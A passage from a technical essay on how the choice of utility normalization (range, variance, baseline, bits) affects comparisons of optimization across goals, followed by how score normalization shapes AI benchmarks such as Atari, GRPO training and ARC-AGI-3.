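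Armstrong concludes that the range has the best formal properties, although it is the crudest of the five. This advantage is smaller for measuring optimization, because a normalized score depends on the default's expected utility as well as the units, and duplicates can change that expected utility even if the range stays the same. When an agent combines several goals, only the units matter, because adding a constant to one goal's utilities doesn't change the decision.

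We can see this by listing one of B's outcomes three times, as someone might who distinguished parcels lost in the depot, on the road and at the door. If all six entries get equal weight, the default probability of a lost parcel rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and B's scores change as follows:

| List | Default expected utility | Range | Baseline | Variance | Yudkowsky's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, each outcome once | 6 | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.935 | 1.75 |
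| B, lost parcel three times | 4 | 0.55 | 0.917 | 1.32 | 2.33 |
| B, on-time parcel three times | 7.33 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| A, each outcome once | 5 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

B's range is 10 in every row. Listing lost parcels three times lowers the default's expected utility to (0 + 0 + 0 + 6 + 8 + 10)/6 = 4, which raises B's gain from 3.5 to 5.5 and puts B ahead of A on all four measures. Listing on-time parcels three times puts B behind A on all four, even though B makes the same deliveries in both cases. With the original list, B was ahead on only some of the measures. The choice of list therefore affects the comparison more than the choice among the four measures does.

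### Where the weights could come from

Even if the three kinds of lost parcel share a single probability, someone has to justify setting it at 1/4 rather than 1/2. Let w be the default probability of a lost parcel, and suppose the other three outcomes are equally likely. B's range-normalized score is then 0.15 + 0.8w. This equals A's score when w is 0.375, because B's default is then worth 5, the same as A's. The baseline-normalized scores are also equal at that value of w.

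The weights could come from a person's beliefs. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the *fundamental prior*, the probabilities someone would assign before seeing any evidence. If they used current beliefs instead, the units would change whenever the person learned something, and people could make choices they knew they would later regret. Their paper leaves open whether there are correct prior probabilities or only facts about each person's psychology. In the second case, two evaluators could give B different scores without either making a mistake.

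Armstrong mentions weighting policies by their complexity, or equally if there are finitely many. Weighting by complexity commonly means halving a policy's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that carries it out. This makes the weights depend less on how someone listed the policies, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. Simple policies can also be very bad, such as leaving every van in the depot, which takes a short program and loses every parcel. If policies like this raise the default probability of a lost parcel to 1/2, and the other outcomes share the rest equally, B gets the same high scores as it did with lost parcels listed three times.

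A physical default is easier to check. Suppose the company sends out 400 parcels on randomly chosen routes and loses 100 of them. The estimate of w is then 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.02, so B's range-normalized score is 0.35, give or take 0.02. That is well below A's 0.45, and describing lost parcels in more detail wouldn't change B's score. Someone still has to decide what counts as a random route, but after that the weights are a matter of fact.

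Experiments like this reveal little about rare outcomes. If one parcel in a thousand led to a crash worth −90, a run of 400 parcels would have a two-in-three chance of including no crash. Yet that crash would greatly affect B's standard deviation and range.

Weighting outcomes by how likely they are also addresses an objection in the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*. The commenter argued that nobody should be able to manipulate the scale by listing impossible outcomes that are wonderful or terrible under one moral theory and neutral under another. The commenter also suggested a reply, which is that someone who doesn't yet know what is possible needs a way of combining theories that won't change when they find out. This is a reason to count impossible outcomes when combining theories to make a decision, but it doesn't apply to A and B, because nobody is combining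 their goals.

### Goals without limits

Some goals have no best or worst outcome. The conditions for expected utility listed at the start rule this out, because they require comparing every outcome with gambles between the best and the worst, but people still specify such goals for machines, such as earning as much money as possible. Peitler and Schlag extend their theorems to infinitely many options only if every member has a best and a worst option in the setting. Even then, a menu can lack a best option, for example if its utilities get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, and the scale runs up to that limit. When the setting has no natural bounds, they suggest normalizing over the menu. That would work for a trading program that can gain or lose only a limited amount today, although its scores would have a different unit every day.

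The standard deviation can be infinite too, even if the default's expected utility is finite. Suppose the default is to toss a coin until it lands heads, with utility 1.5^k if that takes k tosses. The expected utility is the sum of (1.5/2)^k over all k, which is 3. The variance is infinite because it depends on the sum of (1.5²/2)^k, or 1.125^k, which grows without limit. A system that always gets the four-toss result, worth 5.06, gains 2.06 over the default. Its score is still zero if we divide that gain by the range, the standard deviation or the distance to the best outcome, since all three are infinite here.

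Other measures still work in this case. The mean deviation from the median is finite. With a median of 1.5, the mean deviation is also 1.5, and the system scores 1.38 in units of that deviation. The system also scores 3 bits, because the default does at least as well one time in eight. If the value doubled with every toss, the default's expected utility would itself be infinite and the gain could not be calculated, but the system would still score 3 bits.

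A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposes using the value of one extra dollar as the unit, which needs no limits. To allow for theories that place no value on money, the commenter would replace the dollar with a small share of everything the person owns. Armstrong objects that this reflects only how a utility function behaves near the present situation, so two almost identical functions can get very different weights. The commenter also found that using the rule to divide resources can leave too little for a goal with diminishing returns. The less the goal receives, the more utility an extra dollar adds, so its normalized weight falls and it receives even less.

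We could also limit the coin game to a fixed number of tosses. With a limit of 20 tosses, the standard deviation is 9.35 and the system scores 0.22. With a limit of 40, the standard deviation is 33.1 and the score falls to 0.06, although the game has only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting more than 20 tosses.

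## Whether optimization toward different goals can be compared at all

A skeptic would say that the problems with impossible outcomes, arbitrary weights and infinite ranges all have the same cause. A goal determines the order of its own outcomes and the relative distances between them, but not how they compare with the outcomes of another goal. On this view, there is no correct common unit for comparing goals.

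### People and moral theories

The philosopher Daniel Hausman developed this argument for people in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995). He takes literally the idea that utility only represents preference, and asks when one person's preferences are better satisfied than another's. If people can only rank their options, we can match at most three positions between their rankings: the top, the bottom and somewhere in between. Counting the options above and below doesn't help, because how we divide things into options is arbitrary, and once we include gambles there are infinitely many on both sides. Comparison also fails if preferences have strengths but no upper or lower limit, because everyone is then infinitely far from both ends.

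Hausman thinks that if preferences have strengths and limits, the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare them. He argues for this without appealing to fairness. Someone at the bottom of their ranking has none of their preferences satisfied, and nobody can have less than none. Suppose Jill is at the bottom of her ranking, and her preferences then change to match Ira's without making her better or worse off. If her old bottom had been lower than his, the change would have made her better off, contradicting the assumption that it didn't.

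Hausman doesn't recommend the zero-one rule, because its scale covers everything a person has conceived of and so rates people who are good at imagining bliss as worse off than people who aren't. He concludes that wellbeing can't be the satisfaction of preferences. Ruth Weintraub (1996), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, rejects his arguments that the rule is the only option. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord say it is "clearly not the case" that the rule is the only option, because other normalizations exist. But another formula can exist without measuring how well satisfied a preference is, which was Hausman's question.

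Even if Hausman is right, his rule doesn't measure how hard a system optimizes. Systems A and B both reach an expected utility of 9.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, so by his rule their goals are equally well satisfied, although A started from 5 and B from 6. If B's designer has thought of the crash worth −90, B's goal is 99.5% satisfied instead of 95%. The meaning of "satisfied" may require us to match the ends of two scales, but it doesn't follow that moving a tenth of the way along each takes the same amount of optimization. Some goals also lack a best or worst possible outcome. For example, a forecasting program's utility might be the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, which can be at most 0 but has no minimum.

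MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord cite the philosopher John Broome as one of the main skeptics about comparing value across moral theories. Broome argues that each theory has its own unit of value. Total utilitarianism's unit is wellbeing and average utilitarianism's is wellbeing per person, so averaging the two is like averaging a distance and a speed. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman also reject such comparisons. They defend My Favourite Theory, the rule that you should act on whichever theory you find most credible, which doesn't require comparing them.

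Gustafsson later found that this rule, like variance normalization, can recommend a series of choices that every credible theory rates as worse than the opposite series. For example, suppose you have 60% credence in theory S today and 60% in theory T tomorrow. Today you choose an option that S rates 1 better than the alternative and T rates 10 worse. Tomorrow you choose one that T rates 1 better and S rates 10 worse. Both theories rate your two choices together as 9 worse than the opposite choices.

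Refusing to compare creates this problem for people who have to act. Someone who is only measuring optimization can report A's and B's results separately and lose only the comparison. It is therefore easier to remain skeptical about comparisons of optimization than about comparisons in ethics.

### An easy goal and an impossible one

The skeptic's argument against comparing optimization across goals starts with an agent that accepts any goal, as a navigation program accepts any destination. One copy of the agent gets an easy goal, and an identical copy gets an impossible one. If a measure of optimization scores the copies equally because they are the same agent, it doesn't reflect the fact that only one achieves its goal. If it scores them differently, it is measuring something other than the agent. The skeptic concludes that we should compare only agents with the same goal.

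No choice of unit avoids this problem. If a goal is impossible, nothing the agent does changes its expected utility, so its gain and score are both zero whatever we divide by, while the copy with the easy goal has a positive score.

The same thing happens with goals that are merely hard. Suppose a search program tests 100 random candidates and keeps one that works, if any do. One candidate in ten works for the easy goal, and one in a million works for the hard goal. Success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the default is a single random candidate. The program almost always succeeds on the easy goal and succeeds on the hard one about once in 10,000 runs.

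| Measure | Score on the easy goal | Score on the hard goal |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.90 | 0.000099 |
| Variance | 3.00 | 0.099 |
| Baseline, with certain success as the target | 1.00 | 0.000099 |
| Yudkowsky's bits | 3.32 | 0.0020 |

Each measure gives the same program very different scores on the two goals. Adjusting the target to the program's own abilities would give it a score of 1 on both, but a program that tested only ten candidates would also score 1.

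This argument is about difficulty, and it applies even when there is only one goal. A planner scores lower in heavy traffic than on empty roads, even if its goal stays the same. We can compare two systems with the same goal and default because the task is equally hard for both. The argument does show that a normalized score describes an agent, a goal and a situation together. That is acceptable for measuring what a system accomplished, but not for measuring how able it is. Requiring a score to stay the same when someone rescales a utility function doesn't remove the problem, because it only ensures that each goal has one score, however the goal is written.

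### What a normalization could claim

List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, argues that a comparison can be possible even if no evidence settles it, though skeptics often infer the opposite. He calls a comparison *underdetermined* if the evidence is consistent with it but also with some rival, and *indeterminate* if there is also no further fact that makes one of them correct. His model is the philosopher W. V. Quine's account of translation, which holds that incompatible ways of translating a language could fit everything its speakers do. People still translate, because long-standing conventions settle which way to use.

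List argues that, in the same way, people can compare utilities if they treat certain states of affairs as morally significant, or if they assume a fixed connection between utility and something observable. He also distinguishes comparing gains from comparing levels. Comparing gains requires only that the utility functions share a multiplier, and each can keep its own zero. So to compare the gains of A and B, we need only a reason to accept a shared multiplier.

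The boldest reason for using the normalization would be that it reflects a real equality, so that one unit for A is the same amount of something as one unit for B. For people, that something might be a feeling that only the person can experience. The comparison would then have a correct answer, even though the evidence doesn't settle it. But B's utility function is four numbers that a designer wrote down, and no hidden fact about those numbers could make B's unit equal to A's. The case against a real equality is therefore stronger for A and B than for people.

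A comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* gives another reason for doubt, because it shows that a theory's weight can depend on when somebody sets the scale, which wouldn't be true of a real equality between theories. Suppose someone thinks the universe has a 99% chance of having room for a thousand lives and a 1% chance of having room for a billion. They set one unit for total utilitarianism equal to the expected number of lives at stake, about ten million. If the universe turns out to be large, the theory has 100 units at stake and dominates most decisions. If it turns out to be small, the theory has 0.0001 units at stake and hardly matters. If they had waited to learn the universe's size before setting the scale, the theory would have had one unit at stake in either case.

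Many defenders of the zero-one rule make a more modest claim, that the normalization is a fair rule. The least ambitious claim is that the normalization is a convention, like the choice of a meter as the unit of length. A convention can't be false, but we can judge whether it is useful by checking whether the scores help us predict anything.

### Whether fairness supports a measurement

*Anonymity* requires a group's ranking to stay the same if two members swap preferences. The counterpart for measurement is that two systems would swap scores if they swapped goals, defaults and results. Every measure that depends only on p, q and u already meets this condition, because it doesn't take the system's identity as an input. The condition therefore doesn't rule out any unit. In a group, anonymity constrains the ranking because members' preferences conflict. If Alice and Bob have exactly opposite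 preferences, the group can't side with either of them.

We could strengthen the condition by requiring equal units for any two goals that differ only in the names of their outcomes. A program that tries to make a coin land heads would then have the same unit as one that tries to make it land tails. This requirement is reasonable, but it doesn't help us compare A and B, because renaming outcomes can't turn utilities of 0, 0, 10 and 10 into 0, 6, 8 and 10.

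Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, tried to derive a comparison from symmetries of this kind. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the argument seemed to get "something for nothing". He suspected that the hidden assumption was in how it paired the members of one set with those of another, since a different pairing would have given a different result.

The *Pareto condition* requires a group to prefer whatever all its members prefer. For a single system, it amounts to strict monotonicity, which every valid unit already satisfies. For a group, Harsanyi's theorem uses it to derive a weighted sum of the members' utilities but doesn't determine the weights. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler shows that a longer list of axioms doesn't determine them either. Peitler's main rule measures each person's utility as a share of the distance from the point where talks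 fail to the best result that person could get, and adds these shares. If we replace the requirement to treat the parties symmetrically with two conditions, on continuity and independence, the axioms allow any fixed positive weights, such as 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Peitler interprets the weights as bargaining power. The main rule's equal weights therefore come from the symmetry requirement, which doesn't apply to A and B because they aren't bargaining.

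AI systems A and B share no decision in which they could have equal say, so the closest counterpart to normalizing their utility functions is grading on a curve. A school can rescale its history and physics grades to have the same standard deviation. This makes the grades comparable if the same students took both exams, or if the two groups were equally able. If the physics students are better, the rescaled grades hide that difference.

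Dividing by the standard deviation would make scores for A's goal and B's goal comparable in the same way if the same agents had attempted both. But the standard deviations used for the scores of 0.90 and 0.935 come from random outcomes rather than the results of a population of agents, so they don't measure how much better one agent is than another. Of the three principles, only equal say suggests a useful measurement, and it relies on an assumption about ability that someone would have to check.

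### Units from outside the goals

Another approach takes the unit from a resource that both systems can use. In the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the unit already mentioned for goals without limits, under which a dollar has the same value for every theory. He argued that range normalization lets situations nobody will ever face determine what we do. Armstrong objected that the value of a dollar reflects only a theory's local properties. Christiano replied that most actual decisions concern small changes, and that diminishing returns keep local and global properties from diverging too far, especially for someone who can gamble.

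Christiano then corrected a sign error in his reasoning. A theory gains weight as it becomes better off. He had assumed that it loses weight, which would tend to keep the theories in balance. Suppose someone divides $100 between two goals with credences of 60% and 40%, and each goal's utility is the logarithm of the dollars it receives. An extra dollar is worth 1/x to a goal that has x dollars, so equalizing the value of a dollar means multiplying that goal's utility by x. If we set the units at an even split, the best division is $60 and $40. If we keep resetting the units at each new division, the best division becomes $69 and $31, then $77 and $23, and after ten rounds the second goal gets less than $2.

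Christiano concluded that the rule is unsuitable for moral uncertainty but still seems reasonable for learning what someone values. It may also suit measurement, where the spiral doesn't start because a system doesn't receive more money for a higher score.

As a measure, the rule would convert each gain into the extra budget that would add the same expected utility at the current rate. Suppose another dollar per parcel would raise B's expected utility by 0.5, and another dollar of computing time per game would raise A's by 0.05. B's gain of 3.5 is then worth $7 and A's gain of 4.5 is worth $90. Multiplying B's utilities by 100 changes neither figure.

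A's score is high because A gets so little out of an extra dollar, but that could be either because A is already close to perfect or because A wastes money. A system that couldn't use money at all would have an infinite score. Christiano suggested replacing the dollar with a small share of everything the agent owns, but this doesn't help with a game-playing program that owns nothing.

Despite its title, Armstrong's *normalising utility as willingness to pay* has agents pay with their own utility, not with resources. A would pay up to 5 of its units to take over from a random process, and B would pay up to 4 of its units, but nothing shows that 5 of A's units are worth as much as 4 of B's. The framework reinterprets several familiar units without adding evidence for any of them. Armstrong notes that it doesn't seem to cover rules that square utilities, such as variance normalization.

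One commenter asked what it means to "pay utility". Another answered that the agent accepts something bad outside the game to get a better result inside it, and that people often express the amount in dollars. Such trades could provide a common unit, but only for agents that also want something outside the game, and A's only goal is to win.

Some goals already share a unit, and normalizing them does harm. In an example from *Rational Bargaining*, two people want the same item, and one values it at $100 and the other at $50. It seems reasonable to give it to the first person, but a rule that ignores the scale of utilities has to treat them as if both valued it at $50. Peitler therefore drops invariance to scaling for such cases. He also restores the full independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which removing options that the group wouldn't have chosen never changes its choice. The resulting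 rule adds up the dollar amounts without rescaling them.

Similarly, suppose one trading program gains $100 in a market where its best and worst possible results differ by $1,000, and another gains $50 where they differ by $100. Range normalization gives them scores of 0.1 and 0.5, although the first made twice as much money. A and B have no shared unit like dollars. A company that owned both could put a price on a lost game and a late parcel, but the scores would then measure what the systems are worth to the company.

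Computing time is a more promising resource if we measure how much of it a fixed method would need to match the system's result. The simplest method draws outcomes at random from the default and keeps the best one. For A's goal, four draws give an expected utility of 9.38 and five give 9.69, so matching A's 9.5 takes between four and five draws. For B's goal, five draws give 9.46 and six give 9.61, so matching B's 9.5 takes between five and six. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change these counts, but they depend on the default and violate linearity, and matching a system that never fails would take infinitely many draws.

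### Moving the same agent between goals

We can calibrate two thermometers against each other by putting them in the same water. Similarly, we could calibrate optimization scores, though not the utility functions themselves, by giving different goals to the same agent, if it accepts any goal. If a score measures the agent, it should stay the same when the agent's goal changes.

To test this, we could give several such agents the same set of goals and record how much each one gains. We can do this before choosing a unit for each goal, because the unit doesn't affect the ratio between two agents' gains on the same goal. Suppose one agent gains 2 and another gains 1 on the first goal, and they gain 30 and 15 on the second. Units of 1 and 15 give the agents scores of 2 and 1 on both goals, so the second unit should be 15 times as large as the first. If the gains on the second goal had been 15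 and 30, no pair of units would give each agent the same score on both goals.

Normalized scores fail this test even for simple agents. On the easy goal, the search program that tests 100 candidates gains 0.90 and one that tests ten gains 0.55, a ratio of 1.6. On the hard goal, they gain 0.000099 and 0.000009, a ratio of 11. Changing the unit of utility rescales both gains on a goal equally, so the ratios stay different whether the unit is the range, the standard deviation or the distance to a target.

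Counting random draws correctly gives 100 and 10 on both goals, but the count works here because these programs only draw at random. A program that exploits the structure of a problem might do as well as a million random draws on one goal and as well as ten on another. Only experiments can show whether such a program's count varies less between goals than its normalized scores do.

An impossible goal can't be used to compare agents' ability, because every agent gains zero on it. The argument from identical agents therefore shows that a score of zero doesn't prove low ability, but it doesn't rule out comparisons across goals that the agents can affect.

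A little evidence suggests that optimization toward different goals might be comparable. Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models, which ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. But the scores were already adjusted for each model's abilities, and every task involved stacking blocks, so the result is weak evidence about goals as different as winning games and delivering parcels.

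The test also requires agents that can change goals, which excludes natural selection and many simple machines. If A can only play its game and B can only plan deliveries, we would have to link them through other agents that can do both, as examiners link two exams through students who took both. If the ratios between those agents' scores stayed the same across many goals, a common scale for A and B would have a basis that anyone could check. Otherwise, the skeptic would be right that there is no single quantity to compare, even though we could still calculate the scores.

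## What the choice of scale does to capability scores

People who test AI systems routinely compare scores across different goals. A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks for measuring what a system can do, and its tasks often use different units. To average the results, testers have to normalize them, and the normalization they choose can determine which system scores highest.

### Atari games and the human yardstick

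Researchers have long tested game-playing programs on video games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. The human reference score is about 12 points in Boxing and about 42,000 in Seaquest, a submarine game, so Seaquest would dominate an average of raw points. Researchers therefore use the *human-normalized score*, which *EVaDE* (2025) defines as

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

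This is baseline normalization with random play as the default and a human player as the target. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides by the absolute value of the gap between the human and random scores, so that a better agent still gets a higher score in a game where the human did worse than random play.

The agent in the following table is invented, but the random and human scores are the reference values in common use.

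| Game | Random | Human | Agent | Human-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 405 | 14.00 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 84 | 6.99 |
| Frostbite | 65.2 | 4,334.7 | 1,773 | 0.40 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 2,301 | 0.30 |
| Q*bert | 163.9 | 13,455.0 | 4,151 | 0.30 |
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,608 | 0.20 |
| Amidar | 5.8 | 1,719.5 | 177 | 0.10 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 908 | 0.02 |

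The agent's mean score is 2.79, although it is far below the human in six of the eight games. An agent that matched the human in every game would have a mean of 1. Breakout and Boxing make up 94% of the first agent's total because the human barely beat random play in either game. Twelve extra points in Boxing count as much as 41,986 in Seaquest. If the target were the highest possible score (864 in Breakout and 100 in Boxing), the first agent's score would fall from 14.00 to 0.47 in Breakout and from 6.99 to 0.84 in Boxing.

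Researchers used to report the median over games, which is 0.30 here. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that published medians were unreliable. They ran several algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew samples as small as those in the original publications (5 to 20 runs). The medians varied so much that some published figures were far too high or too low, and 50 runs still left substantial uncertainty. They recommended confidence intervals and the *interquartile mean*, which averages the middle half of the scores from all runs and varied much less from sample to sample.

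The interquartile mean is still in use. In November 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* reported values of 0.84, 0.72 and 0.96 for three agents on 26 Atari games. The paper's stated reason for using it is that very high scores on games like Breakout, Boxing and Krull would inflate a simple mean.

The invented agent's interquartile mean is 0.30, which correctly puts it behind the second agent. But the human–random gap is still the unit for every game, and the discarded games can differ between agents. The invented agent's normalized score on Seaquest could also be five times as high without changing its interquartile mean.

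Some researchers instead limit each score. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports scores clipped to between 0 and 1, which would give the invented agent a mean of 0.42. It also reports the *probability of improvement*, which compares two agents game by game and needs no common unit. The invented agent beats the second one in two of eight games, or 25%. With three or more agents, though, these pairwise comparisons can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

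### Rewards divided by their standard deviation

A normalization can also change what a system learns. *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, is a method for training language models. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

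advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the division creates a "question-level difficulty bias". Suppose the model writes eight answers to each of two questions and gets four right on the first and seven right on the second.

| | First question (4 of 8 right) | Second question (7 of 8 right) |
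|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.331 |
| Right and wrong answers, without division | +0.5 and −0.5 | +0.125 and −0.875 |
| Right and wrong answers, with division | +1 and −1 | +0.38 and −2.65 |

The division doubles the advantages on the first question and roughly triples them on the second, so the second question gains about 50% in weight relative to the first. A question with one right answer in eight would gain just as much.

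People sometimes overstate this bias. The division makes the average *squared* advantage equal to 1 for every question with mixed results, which is variance normalization applied to each question separately. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves get larger advantages than evenly split ones. In the example, the single wrong answer on the second question does get a larger advantage, but the average size of the advantages is 0.66 on that question and 1 on the first, which is evenly split.

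The effect is clearer if we ask how much the training values an improvement. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, a small increase in a question's success rate p has the weight

1/√(p(1 − p)).

The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 3.3 at 90% and 10 at 99%, and it rises the same way toward 0%. GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over all questions, rather than the average success rate.

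The choice of scale can reverse a preference between two models. Suppose a model solves one question 50% of the time and another 90% of the time. One change to the model would raise the first rate to 60%, and another would raise the second rate to 98%. The first change adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 8, so the first is better for the average success rate. On GRPO's scale, the second change is better because it adds 0.36, while the first adds 0.20.

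A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division and uses only the reward minus the group's mean, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Every percentage point then has the same weight. Both methods have the same ideal result, a model that solves every question, but they distribute the training differently.

Leaving out the division makes sense if every correct answer is worth the same, because the rewards then already have a common unit. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that other training methods usually calculate one standard deviation over a batch of questions. That also gives every question in the batch the same unit.

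### A ceiling on ARC-AGI-3

Clipping the Atari scores stopped two games from dominating the average, but it also hid the difference between an agent that slightly beats the human and one that does ten times as well. That difference now matters on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measures how many actions a system needs to finish each level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the basic formula as

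level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the system takes)².

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on a level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The maximum for a level is 115%, although the paper's full formula squares a ratio capped at 1.15, which would allow 132%. Later levels count more toward the score for the whole game, which cannot exceed 100%.

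To set the baseline, the foundation had about ten members of the public try each game for the first time. For each level, it ranks the players who finished by their number of actions and takes the *upper median*, which is third place if four or five people finished. It originally used the second-best player, but it explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that one lucky early choice could set a standard that later players had no fair chance of matching. At the same time, it raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would lower a strong overall result less. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

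A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical *successful* player, not the average person. Only 2 of 14 players finished one of the public games. Since players must finish each level to reach the next, the baseline comes from a more select group of players in the later levels, which count the most.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on the adapted set-up but about 30 points lower on the standard one, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*.

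On the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had argued for these two settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official set-up and that, by OpenAI's account, the settings put it ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5. The foundation replied that official scores use the same conditions for every company's models to keep the comparison fair. Which of two models scores higher can therefore depend on the set-up, even if the games and the formula stay the same.

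A score of 100% doesn't show how much better than the baseline a system is. In its adapted run at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average, yet it scored 98.6%. If the baseline for a level is 100 actions, a system that needs 80 gets the same score for that level as one that needs 8. We therefore can't tell from GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% whether it is more efficient than GPT-6 Astra.

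The forum commenter momom2 objected that the scoring cannot measure superhuman performance and is close to a yes-or-no test of whether a system matches the best human. The first criticism is correct, but the second is overstated because the formula gives partial credit below the baseline, and the baseline is no longer close to the best human's performance.

Without the limit, the score would have the same problem as the Atari mean, because one extreme result could dominate it. The foundation gives the example of a level that people finish in 20 actions and an AI finishes in 2 by exploiting a flaw. The ratio is 10, and its square is 100, enough to outweigh every other level in the game.

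Even without such flaws, the choice of baseline can change which system has the higher average ratio. Suppose system V finishes two levels in 10 and 40 actions, and system W takes 20 for each. If the human baseline is 20 for both levels, V's ratios are 2 and 0.5 and W's are both 1, so V has the higher average, 1.25 to 1. If the baseline is 10 for the first level and 40 for the second, V's ratios are both 1 and W's are 0.5 and 2, so W leads by the same amount.

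The *geometric mean*, which multiplies n ratios and takes the nth root, gives a tie in both cases. The baseline cancels whenever we compare two systems this way. But a single unfinished level, with a ratio of zero, would make the score zero.

### One scale for many tests

Another way around a ceiling is to link each test to harder ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

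score(m, b) = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. For example, on a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, a model with capability 1.60 should score 31%, and one with capability 2.65 should score 79%.

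Like utilities, these numbers have an arbitrary zero and unit. For example, the predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty is halved and every slope is doubled. Ho and colleagues fix the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Separate utility functions each have their own zero and unit, but all the models' capability scores share the same ones because overlapping tests connect the models. This makes differences between models comparable. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so o1-mini was about 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That percentage would be the same with any other choice of zero and unit.

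Some evidence suggests that the scale measures something useful. Ho and colleagues compared it with models' *time horizons*, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. A straight-line fit between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon had an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The median R² was 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison.

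A harder test is to hide some results and predict them. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) did this for programs that control robots. It hid all of a program's results on one benchmark, refitted the scale and predicted the hidden scores from the program's other benchmarks. The average error was 6.8 percentage points, about the same as the 6.4 for a model in the style of Ho and colleagues'. We wouldn't expect this to work if the benchmarks had nothing in common. Two benchmarks for two-armed robots predicted each other well, as did two for one-armed robots, but these tasks are so similar that they are weak evidence about very different goals.

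Exam boards have dealt with the same problem for about a century. The strongest way to link two tests is *equating*, which makes their scores interchangeable. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists six requirements:

- The tests measure the same thing.
- People take them under the same conditions.
- Both are highly and equally reliable.
- At every level of ability, it makes no difference to test takers which test they take.
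- The conversion is the same whichever group of test takers supplies the data.
- Converting a score from the first test to the second and back returns the original score.

Moses describes these as ideals that real exams rarely meet in full. If two groups take different exams, a set of questions given to both, called an *anchor test*, can be used to separate differences in ability from differences in difficulty. Ho and colleagues link the benchmarks on their scale in a similar way, through models that have taken several of them.

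AI benchmarks fall well short of most of these requirements. A coding test and a test of recognizing places in photographs don't measure the same thing. Testing conditions also differ, because Ho and colleagues include results that other evaluators obtained with different set-ups. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a set-up can matter. The conversion also depends on which models the data come from. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. The scale is therefore closer to what Moses calls comparable scales, a weaker link that depends on who takes the tests.

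Each fit gives every benchmark one difficulty and one slope, shared by all models, and gives each model a single capability score. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. A different selection of benchmarks could therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose model V is 2 units above average at coding and average with images, while W is average at coding and 1.5 units above average with images. If the fit simply averaged one test of each kind, V would lead by 1 to 0.75. With a second image test, W would lead by 1 to 0.67.

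### Counting compute instead of points

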